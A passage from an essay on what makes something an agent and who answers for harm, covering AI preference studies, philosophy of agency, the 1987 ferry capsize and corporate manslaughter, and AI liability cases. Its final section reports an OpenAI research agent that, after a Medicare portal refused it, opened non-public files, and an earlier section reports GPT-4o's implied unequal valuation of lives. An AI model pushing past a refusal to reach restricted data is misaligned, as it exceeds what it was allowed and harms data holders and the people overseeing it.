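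They first looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

They then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome *x* an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. On this summary, the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

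P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the parrot's average is one unit higher than the bicycle's, and the square root in the formula also equals one, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. This summary predicted choices better as models got larger.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the values predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest value more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers say it may deny such preferences when asked directly. They conclude that language models have developed value systems "in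 a meaningful sense".

The lack of cycles is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Someone who always picked the outcome that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and would not care about any of the outcomes. The result about open questions is better evidence, because it links the values to a different kind of answer. But saying which painting you would save doesn't show that you would actually save it.

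The format of the questions also matters. A model that could answer only "A" or "B" had no way to say that an American life and a Japanese life are worth the same, so a slight bias in its answers could look like a firm preference. Reversing the order of the options can also mislead, because a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between everything. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested models' preferences on cultural questions and found that the answers often changed with small changes in how the questions were presented. This casts doubt on particular findings, such as the exchange rate between lives, more than on the general finding that larger models choose more consistently. It is reasonable to conclude that these models have some stable tendencies to favour one outcome over another in their answers.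 This experiment did not test whether the same tendencies would guide a model that could spend money or send emails.

### Useful descriptions and inner states

Even if a model passed every behavioural test, philosophers would disagree about whether it had reasons. Dennett's view is the most favourable to machines. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone; we can rely on its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven; or we can take what he called the *intentional stance*, assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. In practice, the only good way to play against a strong chess program is to assume that it wants to win and has noticed your threat. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, because being predictable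 in this way is all there is to having them.

Dennett thought that the patterns the intentional stance reveals are really there in the behaviour, whether or not anyone notices them, although critics often take him to mean that beliefs are just a convenient fiction. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses Dennett's idea to define a minimal kind of goal. A chess program has the goal of capturing its opponent's queen if saying so helps us understand its moves better. Saying that a pocket calculator wants to get sums right adds nothing, because there is no state that the calculator keeps trying to reach or maintain.

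Realists about the mind think that a belief or desire must be an internal state of the right kind, not only a pattern in behaviour. In an example from Dennett, an engineer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The code contained no such rule, and the early queen moves were a by-product of everything else the program did. Dennett was willing to say that the program had the belief. The standard theory of action holds that beliefs and desires *cause* what we do, so a realist who accepts it will object that a pattern in the program's moves cannot have caused those moves.

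In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block gave a more extreme example, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Dennett could answer that no such machine could exist, because there are too many possible conversations to store, so anything that talks that well must work in some other way. This is a fair point about what we should believe when we meet a good talker, but it does not show that having beliefs is only a matter of behaviour. The mouse test would not settle the matter either, because Block's machine could also store suitable replies to news about ice.

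Realists disagree about which internal states are needed. In work that Dung discusses, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a program acts for reasons if it represents the results of its actions and how valuable they are, and chooses on that basis. Psychologists can test for something similar in animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the rats associate the pellets with sickness while the lever was out of reach. When the lever came back but no longer delivered pellets, these rats pressed it less than other rats did. Pressing it had never led to anything unpleasant, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they knew about the pellets. A creature with only a habit of pressing would have carried on. The mouse on the ice could pass its test without this ability, because it had many runs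 to form a new habit.

Dung agrees that this is a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, but he does not think it amounts to acting for reasons. He thinks the reasons must belong to the system itself. He proposes that a system meets this requirement if it has beliefs that it can combine and revise, and can also reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. He leaves open whether less would be enough. If not, neither rats nor dogs act for reasons, and the rationality condition is again much too narrow to cover every agent.

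Realists can look inside a language model more easily than inside a person. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity how much it valued an outcome. As models grew larger, the probe's estimates came to predict the models' choices almost as well as values calculated from the choices did. The larger models therefore contain information about value, but they may not use it when they choose. To show that they do, researchers would have to change the internal activity that carries this information and see whether the models' choices changed to match, as Lindsey did with the pattern for "bread".

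### Agents that keep themselves going

The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran thinks both sides are focusing on the wrong thing. In a 2009 paper with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, he proposed three conditions that even the simplest agent must meet.

- *Individuality*: it keeps itself distinct from its surroundings through its own activity.
- *Asymmetry*: it is the source of its interactions with its surroundings and can regulate them.
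- *Normativity*: it regulates them by standards of its own, so it can succeed or fail by those standards.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. The sugar supplies the energy and materials with which the bacterium repairs its wall and runs the motors that drive it, so it will die if it keeps swimming the wrong way. A thermostat can be right or wrong only by its owner's standards. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, conclude that a language model is not an agent, because it does not produce or maintain itself and has no standards of its own. They compare it to a library that talks, and allow that it partly meets the asymmetry condition.

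If a being must continually act to stay in existence, some things are clearly good or bad for it. This explains why a bacterium has something to lose and a chess program does not, which the other accounts leave out. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock keeps itself charged, but that isn't enough to meet this condition, because it doesn't make or repair its own wheels as a bacterium rebuilds its working parts.

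Self-maintenance, however, seems too strong a requirement for all agency. A robot might plan, argue and keep appointments just as people do, yet rely on a factory to replace its worn parts. Dung thinks it implausible to deny that a system that behaves and functions just like a human being is an agent. Barandiaran could reply that the robot only imitates agency. But a hospital patient who depends on machines for her breathing, food and circulation is still an agent when she asks a nurse to open the window. Barandiaran could point out that her cells still maintain themselves, but it is hard to see why they, rather than her wish for fresh air, should determine whether asking is something she does. Self-maintenance is more convincing as an explanation of how agency first arose, and of why anything matters to living agents, than as a requirement for every agent.

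### Profiles instead of verdicts

Some philosophers think we should stop looking for a single answer to whether a machine is an agent. Dung measures agency along five dimensions. The table lists them, with his examples of systems that have a little of each and an example of something that has none.

| Dimension | What it measures | Has at least a little | Has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others | Bacterium, chess program | Pocket calculator |
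| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and learning | Any animal | Chatbot that waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Any animal, some robots | Model that only writes text |
| Planning | Learning to take steps towards later goals | Scrub jay | Animal with only hard-wired responses |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Human being, perhaps some intelligent animals | Bacterium |

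On this view, one system is more of an agent overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system meets this condition. MacDermott and colleagues, who use a different list of dimensions, say that the Go program AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than people do but has far fewer options.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven capacities for agency: representing the situation, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this independently. They describe a sponge larva, which has no nervous system but can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle. They rate both the larva and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the shape of a room low on these capacities, but see little reason to deny that either is an agent.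 A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it does not use information about its surroundings to get there.

Others divide agency into levels, each of which includes the one below. In a 2024 report on the welfare of AI systems, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe three. Intentional agents pursue goals through beliefs and desires, reflective agents can also endorse or reject those beliefs and desires, and rational agents can also assess whether they are justified. These levels are better for comparing a dog with a person than a dog with a machine, because a machine may have part of a higher level while lacking much of a lower one. A language model can write an assessment of an argument for taking a job even if it has no desires.

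Profiles make it easier to say what changes when engineers add to a system. On Dung's account, a model that only writes text for people to act on has no efficacy. Chai and Railton describe a program built on such a model that checks what films are showing, considers what you like and buys you a ticket without instructions for each step. The underlying model may be the same in both cases, so if the second system is more of an agent, the agency belongs to the whole system and not only to the model.

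But profiles don't entirely remove the need for a yes-or-no answer. Dung himself says an agent must be at least minimally goal-directed, and he uses Dennett's test to decide what qualifies. Barandiaran would reject that test, so he and Dung would still disagree about whether a chess program belongs on the chart. The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. MacDermott and colleagues include self-preservation, while Dung and Chai and Railton leave it out.

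### Goals that someone else set

Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, while the systems work out the steps. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and it chooses the route. This might suggest that the taxi has no goals of its own and so is not an agent.

But passengers also tell human taxi drivers where to go, and nobody thinks this stops the drivers from acting. We did not choose all of our own goals either, since evolution gave us hunger and our parents taught us to want clean hands. As with the argument from having been programmed, where something or its goals came from does not by itself determine whether it can act.

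A better argument is that the human driver has a reason to accept the passenger's goal. He wants the fare, and he can refuse to take someone who is drunk and abusive. The driverless taxi doesn't accept the address in order to get something else. This is a real difference, but agency can't require a further reason for every goal, because any chain of reasons has to end with a goal that has none. A hungry baby has no further reason for wanting milk, yet wanting milk explains why she reaches for the bottle. So a goal can explain the steps a being takes even if it has no reason for having that goal.

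Dung treats the ability to develop new goals as the mark of a high degree of autonomy, not as a minimum requirement. A cat has this ability, since it acquires new likes and dislikes. Some language models may also have preferences that nobody assigned to them. OpenAI presumably did not intend GPT-4o to value lives differently by country, so if Mazeika and colleagues are right about its preferences, training produced them by accident.

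Barandiaran's objection to language models would still hold if they invented all their own goals, because they would have nothing at stake in reaching them. The objection does not apply to a carthorse, even though the horse goes wherever its driver wants. If the driver falls asleep, the horse may take the cart back to its stable, whereas a driverless taxi with a sleeping passenger will carry on to the address it was given.

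## A ferry disaster: agency as being answerable

If a carthorse takes its cart home while the driver sleeps and knocks someone down on the way, people will demand an explanation from the driver, not the horse. Under the accountability condition, the horse is therefore not an agent, even though it found the way home. A company is in almost the opposite position, because its lawyers can explain, apologise and pay on its behalf, but it is hard to say what it does beyond what its staff do.

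### The bow doors

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Soon after it passed the harbour wall and picked up speed, water poured onto the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. The official summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193.

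Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, traced how the doors came to be open.

- Mark Stanley, the assistant bosun, was supposed to close them. He was asleep in his cabin and did not hear the call to stations.
- The bosun was the last man on the car deck, but he did not think that closing the doors was part of his job.
- Leslie Sabel, the chief officer, had to make sure that the doors were secure. He thought he saw Stanley coming and left for the bridge, where he was also supposed to be at sailing time.
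- Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from the bridge. The company's standing orders told captains to assume that a ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem, and nobody had.

The inquiry suspended Lewry's certificate for a year and Sabel's for two. Sheen also blamed the managers. In 1983 a sister ship had sailed with her doors open, apparently because another assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Two years later a captain asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Managers passed his memo round and added jokes. One manager asked whether captains also needed a light to tell them that the storekeeper was awake and sober. The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

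Sheen held everyone in management at fault, from the directors down to the junior superintendents, and wrote that the "body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ferry Owners Take Blame for Disaster, Admit Errors*, the company's lawyer told the inquiry that the company "takes full responsibility for this casualty".

### Why the prosecution failed

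An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being can commit manslaughter. The judge, Mr Justice Turner, rejected this, but in October 1990 he told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior of the seven people for lack of evidence. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, as the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported.

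The main reason was the identification doctrine. The Law Commission for England and Wales explains in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) that, under this rule, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty. Lord Reid had given the reasoning in an earlier case. A company has no mind or hands, so it must act through people. When someone this senior acts within his sphere, he acts as the company rather than as its servant or delegate, and "his mind is the mind of the company". Turner found too little evidence to convict any such person of manslaughter, so the case against the company failed too.

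A large company could therefore protect itself by dividing responsibility among many people. No single person had been in charge of safety at P&O's predecessor. This was one of Sheen's criticisms, and also one of the reasons nobody could be identified with the company's failure. The Law Commission found only four prosecutions of companies for manslaughter in English legal history. The only conviction was of a "one-man company", where it was easy to say whose mind was the company's.

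The courts upheld the doctrine after another disaster. In 1997 an express train passed signals warning it to slow down and hit a freight train at Southall in west London, killing seven passengers. The express had two safety systems that could have prevented the crash, but both were switched off, and the driver was alone in the cab. The operating company admitted a health and safety offence, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management", but the manslaughter charges failed. In the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the prosecution argued that a series of minor management failures could add up to gross negligence by the company. The judges rejected this and left any reform to Parliament.

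Parliament changed the rule in the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. Liability no longer depends on the guilt of any individual. An organisation commits the offence if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and falls far below what can reasonably be expected of it. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure. The jury may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. The Act came into force in April 2008. A few weeks later Steven Berry, who worked for Lion Steel, fell 13 metres through a skylight while repairing a roof, and the company pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter (*Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited*, Gilbart, 2012).

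Under the new rule, a jury in the ferry case could have considered together the jokes about the light, the standing orders and the lack of anyone in charge of safety, without asking whether any one manager was guilty. But a law that punishes companies does not show that companies act. Until 1846 English law required owners to forfeit a cart or horse that had killed someone, though a cart is not an agent. Lord Hoffmann, whom the Court of Appeal quotes, said of a similar problem that the question was "one of construction rather than metaphysics". He meant that judges should ask whose knowledge or conduct a particular law was meant to treat as the company's.

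### Three directors and a warning light

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit defend the metaphysical claim in *Group Agency* (2011). Their definition of an agent, which Dai (2024) quotes in *Beyond Personhood*, has three parts. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and can process both to intervene when the world does not match its aims. The definition is undemanding, since a simple robot meets it and is List and Pettit's first example. It is harder to show that a company has such states itself, and that we are not just using shorthand for its members' beliefs and aims.

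List and Pettit's main argument is about voting. Suppose that a ferry company has three directors, who have agreed to buy warning lights if and only if two things are true:

- P: ferries sometimes sail with their doors open.
- Q: a light on the bridge would prevent this.

Ann believes both P and Q. Ben believes P but thinks captains would ignore the light. Clare believes Q but thinks the crews always close the doors.

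| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clare | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". Such conflicts need not be rare. If each director were equally likely to accept or reject P and Q, and all these judgements were independent, six of the 64 equally likely combinations of opinions would produce this conflict, or about 9%.

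A board that has to decide whether to buy the lights must resolve this inconsistency. If it votes only on P and Q and accepts what follows, it buys the lights against the wishes of two directors out of three. It could instead vote only on the conclusion and refuse to buy them, but then it has to give up P or Q, although most directors accept each. Either way, the board disagrees with most of its directors on at least one point.

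List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. When a group has to judge connected propositions such as these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of consistent opinions that members might hold;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of views.

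The third requirement is usually the easiest to give up. A group that gives it up cannot treat its view on each question as a report of what its members think about that question.

The gap can be wider than in the table. Suppose there are three premises and each director rejects a different one. Two of the three directors accept each premise, so a board that votes on the premises will accept the conclusion, although every director rejects it. If someone asks why the company bought the lights, the answer will be reasoning that no director accepts.

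This is a strong argument against treating a group's views as a summary of its members' views, but weaker evidence that the group has a mind of its own. Anyone who knew the procedure and how the directors had voted on the premises could work out the board's view, as List and Pettit accept. A spreadsheet could do the same calculation, and we would not say that it believed anything about ferries. Unlike the spreadsheet, though, the board has to act on its conclusions. If it accepts P in January and Q in March, and someone proposes buying the lights in June, the directors must either buy them or reopen an earlier decision. A group that handles such conflicts well will behave over time much like a single person with a settled opinion. Dennett would count that kind of pattern as belief, but a realist about the mind would require more than the pattern.

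### Fit to be held responsible

List and Pettit do not think every agent is responsible. According to Dai, they give three necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible.

- *Normative significance*: it faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
- *Judgemental capacity*: it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options in those terms.
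- *Relevant control*: it has the control it needs to choose between them.

The ferry company seems to meet the first and third. The choice about the lights affected passengers' safety, and how quickly the company later fitted them shows that it could have done so earlier. It also had the evidence, from the 1983 incident and the captain's memo. Its understanding is doubtful, because the people who knew about the danger and the people who could have done something about it never brought their knowledge and power together.

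This raises a problem for List and Pettit. The board in their example is orderly, whereas Sheen described a company whose managers dealt with a question of life and death by scribbling on a memo. If a company has to be well organised to be an agent, a badly organised one may escape blame, just as it did under the identification doctrine. A good answer is that the company was organised about some things. It kept to a demanding timetable, and one manager had written to staff at Zeebrugge urging them to get the ferries away early. We blame a person who plans his holidays carefully but never checks his brakes, because he can think ahead and could have done so about the brakes. The same reasoning applies to a company that was able to pursue punctuality but did not pursue safety.

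The most common objection to group agency is that only members act. Stanley slept, Lewry gave the order to sail, and a few managers rejected the lights. Once we have listed everything these people did, there seems to be nothing more that the company did. The individuals also had their own reasons, even when they acted for the company. If Ben orders the lights because the board has voted for them, we can explain this by saying that he knows about the vote and wants to do his job.

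The objection is right that a company does something only if somebody does something. But an arm goes up only if muscles contract, and we do not conclude that only muscles act. This reverses Hyman's comparison of a person to a university. List and Pettit add that the group's decision often explains what happened better than any individual's does. If Ben had been ill, Clare would have ordered the lights, because the board had arranged for somebody to do it. List reasons the same way about a person's intentions and neurons.

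Ben still differs from a muscle because he has reasons and can refuse, for instance by resigning rather than ordering the lights. The company's control over what its staff do therefore depends on their agreement, unlike our control over our arms. This makes a company an unusual agent, but it does not obviously disqualify it. A general's control over a battle also depends on his soldiers' obedience, and we still say that he attacked.

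Another worry is that blaming a company lets the guilty people hide behind it. Pettit answers that the individuals' guilt sometimes does not add up to the whole wrong, because each may have made a small mistake or relied reasonably on someone else. His example of the Herald supports him only in part, because Sheen did find serious faults in particular people. But no individual decided that ferries should sail without anyone reporting that the doors were closed. That practice was part of how the company ran its ships, and it would probably have continued if any one manager had been replaced.

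### "He did it"

So far the argument has assumed that we first find out whether something is an agent and then ask whether it must answer for what it did. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart once suggested the reverse. In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), he argued that when we say "he did it", we are mainly ascribing responsibility rather than describing something, just as we claim a right when we say "this is mine".

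Hart modelled this on the work of a judge. A judge who decides that there is a contract is reaching a verdict, not reporting a further fact beyond the offer and the acceptance. The other side can defeat that verdict by pleading, for example, that someone tricked them into signing. Hart thought that judgements about action also stand until someone offers a suitable excuse, such as "it was an accident". This would answer Wittgenstein's question about the raised arm. "She raised her arm" would differ from "her arm went up" because we hold the student responsible when we say the first, not because of something inside her, such as a volition.

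If Hart was right, the accountability condition would be true almost by definition, because calling something an agent would mean treating it as answerable. We could also settle whether the ferry company really acted just by deciding whether to hold it responsible, without any metaphysics.

Peter Geach, a British logician, raised the most influential objection in *Ascriptivism* (1960). People often use the words "he did it" without holding anybody responsible, for instance after "if". Consider this argument:

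1. If the captain ordered the ship to sail, the harbour log will show it.
2. The captain ordered the ship to sail.
3. So the harbour log will show it.

The argument is valid. But someone who asserts the first line ascribes nothing to the captain, who may turn out to have ordered nothing. If the same words in the second line were an ascription and not a description, their meaning would change between the two lines, and the conclusion would not follow. Geach concluded that we must be able to state that someone did something before we condemn him for it.

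George Pitcher, an American philosopher, pointed out in the same year that most reports of action have nothing to do with blame. If we say that Lewry drank some tea, there is usually nothing for him to answer for. Hart conceded in 1968, when he left this essay out of his collection *Punishment and Responsibility* and wrote that he no longer thought its main claims defensible. In a sentence from that book, which the Law Commission quotes, he says that civilised legal systems punish serious crimes only if the accused did "the outward act of a crime" in a certain state of mind. He now treated the act as separate from what makes a person responsible for it.

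A follower of Hart could try to avoid Geach's objection by saying that "he did it" states the fact that it is *proper* to hold him responsible, since a statement of fact can follow "if". But we then have to ask what makes it proper. If a passenger accuses a sailor of leaving a door open and the sailor asks why he should answer for it, the natural reply is "because you left it open". On the revised view, this reply means only that he should answer for it because he should answer for it. Doing something therefore seems to be one of the reasons people have to answer for it, so it cannot consist in having to answer.

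Hart's idea about excuses still holds. We often treat an act as somebody's until we hear of a reason not to, and courts largely work this way. But his idea describes how we decide whether someone acted, and a rule about who has to prove what does not tell us what an action is.

### Resentment

P. F. Strawson gave accountability a deeper role without making Hart's claim about language. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he described what he called the reactive attitudes, including resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, indignation and guilt, which we feel in response to the good or ill will that people show us. If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but you will normally resent it only in the second case.

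Strawson distinguished two ways in which we give up resentment. Sometimes we learn that the person did not see our hand, or that somebody pushed them. We then stop resenting this injury but still treat them as someone we can resent. In other cases we learn that the person is a small child or has a severe mental illness, and we move, partly or wholly, from the participant stance to the objective stance.

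Strawson argued that we could not give up attitudes such as resentment altogether, even if someone proved that determinism is true, because they are part of having relationships with other people. He was replying to the many philosophers who thought we must prove that people have free will before we can decide whether resentment is justified. Some of his followers conclude that to be responsible just *is* to be a suitable target for these attitudes. This is a much better candidate for a constitutive claim than Hart's, but it is about responsibility, not agency. Resentment is a response to the will that someone showed in acting, so there must already be an action and something like a will.

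The victims' families could resent the ferry company as well as its managers. Whether they were right to do so depends on whether a company can show ill will or indifference. Their anger alone cannot settle that, because people also get angry with things that can show neither, such as the sea.

Strawson's remarks on children suggest a more modest way answerability might help to make agents. He says parents cannot treat a young child wholly as something to manage or wholly as a responsible adult. They move gradually from one to the other, and they often ask a three-year-old to explain herself before she is fully able to. Being asked is part of how she learns to consider her reasons in advance. Pettit makes a similar proposal about companies. If courts hold a company responsible for its safety record, its managers have a motive to set up ways of considering safety, and the company becomes more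 fit to be held responsible. Both suggestions are plausible, but they describe how one kind of agent turns into another, since the child must already be doing things before anyone can ask her why.

### The kitten and the goldfish

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, starts from the claim that being an agent is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. She says she is assuming this rather than arguing for it, since she finds it "tremendously plausible". She also explains well why philosophers lose sight of it. They tend to begin with cases like one from Ishtiyaque Haji, in which a kitten kills the neighbour's goldfish. We would blame a cruel youth who drained the bowl, but it would be wrong to blame the kitten. This leads us to look for what the youth has and the kitten lacks, and so to forget how much they share. Both did something to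 the goldfish, whereas a crack in the bowl would only have let the water out.

She thinks animals are not responsible because they do not understand right and wrong, and perhaps because instinct gives them less freedom. Neither prevents them from acting. A bored cat may be unable to stop itself from stalking a mouse, she says, but it still controls which way it goes round a bush and when it pounces.

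Steward uses a human example to show that what makes something an action may be different from what makes it praiseworthy. A mother sees her children trapped in a burning house, and nobody else can save them. She may be unable to keep herself from running in, yet she surely acts, and most people would praise her. Steward counts this as an action because some details were still up to her, such as whether to go in by the front door or the back. Critics object that nobody praises her for choosing a door, so her responsibility cannot depend on these alternatives. Steward replies that it depends on them only indirectly, because if no such details had been up to her, there would have been no action to praise.

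A philosopher who thinks that action is compatible with determinism will reject this use of the example, but can still accept the order of explanation. List and Pettit accept it too, since they define an agent first and then add three conditions for responsibility. Unlike them, Steward requires an agent to have a body and a point of view, which a company does not have. If she is right about both agency and its priority over responsibility, the ferry company was not morally responsible for anything. The families would then have had only people to blame, and the 2007 Act would be useful for making organisations safer, but not for giving a guilty agent what it deserves.

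Babies give even clearer evidence than kittens that something can act without being answerable. In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee used ribbons to connect the ankles of babies about ten weeks old to mobiles above their cots, so that kicking moved the mobiles. The babies soon kicked much more often, while babies who saw a mobile move without controlling it did not. It would be absurd to ask a ten-week-old to justify her kicking, but it is natural to say that she was moving the mobile. A sceptic could call this simple learning, and the experiment does not prove that she had a reason. Simple learning is a less convincing explanation when a ten-month-old grabs her grandfather's glasses, looks at his face and does it again.

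A defender of the accountability condition could say that babies count as agents because they will be answerable one day. This does not help with the kitten, which will never be able to explain itself, and an ability the baby will have in five years does not seem to make it an agent now, when it is moving the mobile. The defender could also weaken the idea of answering to include responding to correction, as puppies do when we scold them. But then an agent would not have to give reasons or accept blame, and those requirements are what made the condition different from the others.

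People have sometimes gone further than scolding. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child. The judges presumably thought the sow had done it, and they were probably right, but they were wrong to think she could answer for it.

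## An airline chatbot and a government portal: who answers for a machine

Nobody has tried a computer program in court the way the judges at Falaise tried the sow. But programs now advise customers and carry out tasks for people, and when one of them does harm, people want someone to be held responsible. In a 2024 Canadian case, an airline seemed to suggest that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

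### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. This was false, because the airline's policy, on another page that the reply linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights there and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

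According to tribunal member Christopher Rivers's decision in the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The quoted words are his account of what the argument implied, though people often attribute them to the airline.

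He rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The defence would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been an agent. An employer normally has to answer for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work, so if a call-centre worker had given Moffatt the same advice, Air Canada could not have avoided liability by blaming the worker. The airline was therefore responsible whether the chatbot was part of its website or more like an employee, and Rivers didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had done anything in a philosopher's sense. He also didn't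 need to know how it worked, which Air Canada never told him. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been a much simpler program than a modern language model.

### Files on a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent then opened files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found that the agent had seen health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

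OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The company told the Australian government four weeks later by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

An Australian Senate inquiry then called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened the hearing in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." Kwon called the breaches accidental and said OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately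 and monitor its models more closely during training.

The apology covered both the access in June, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for, and the four weeks of silence after the company knew. We can hold OpenAI to account for the silence without a theory of whether machines act, because people at the company could have written to Canberra in August and did not. We don't need such a theory for the email they finally sent, either. The Guardian reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write it, but nobody suggested that the program, rather than the company, had given the notice.

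Responsibility for the access is harder to assign. One offence in Australia's federal Criminal Code, for example, covers a person who intends to access restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. The people at OpenAI had only wanted research on medical spending, and they say they learned in August what had happened. If anything had the intention in June, it was the model, which is not a legal person.

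In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was still talking about punishment for OpenAI (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*), but the company has faced none so far. The police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. HeadTopics also says that the agent broke no current law, but Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), an Arabic report based on the Associated Press, says this is unclear.

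On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and announced a new regulator for AI safety. Until now, companies could choose whether to report such breaches, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament (LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*). One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider a new offence for companies that develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, and no draft of the offence is public yet.

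The people involved described the machine in incompatible ways. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like", as one might say of a pushy salesman. His home affairs minister, Tony Burke, compared it to a gun when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". If ministers can describe the machine as a salesman or a gun and support the same offence, the offence does not depend on which description is right. It would punish the company for its own failure, whether or not what the model did counts as "conduct".

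### Rules that leave the question open

California has already gone further with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under this law, people and companies sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 is compatible with the view that systems act autonomously. It only stops defendants from using that autonomy as an excuse, much as a dog's owner can't avoid paying for a bite by arguing that the dog acted on its own. Liability isn't automatic, because defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. If a hospital's program recommends a dangerous dose, for example, the hospital can't argue that the program acted alone, but it can show that a nurse entered the wrong weight.

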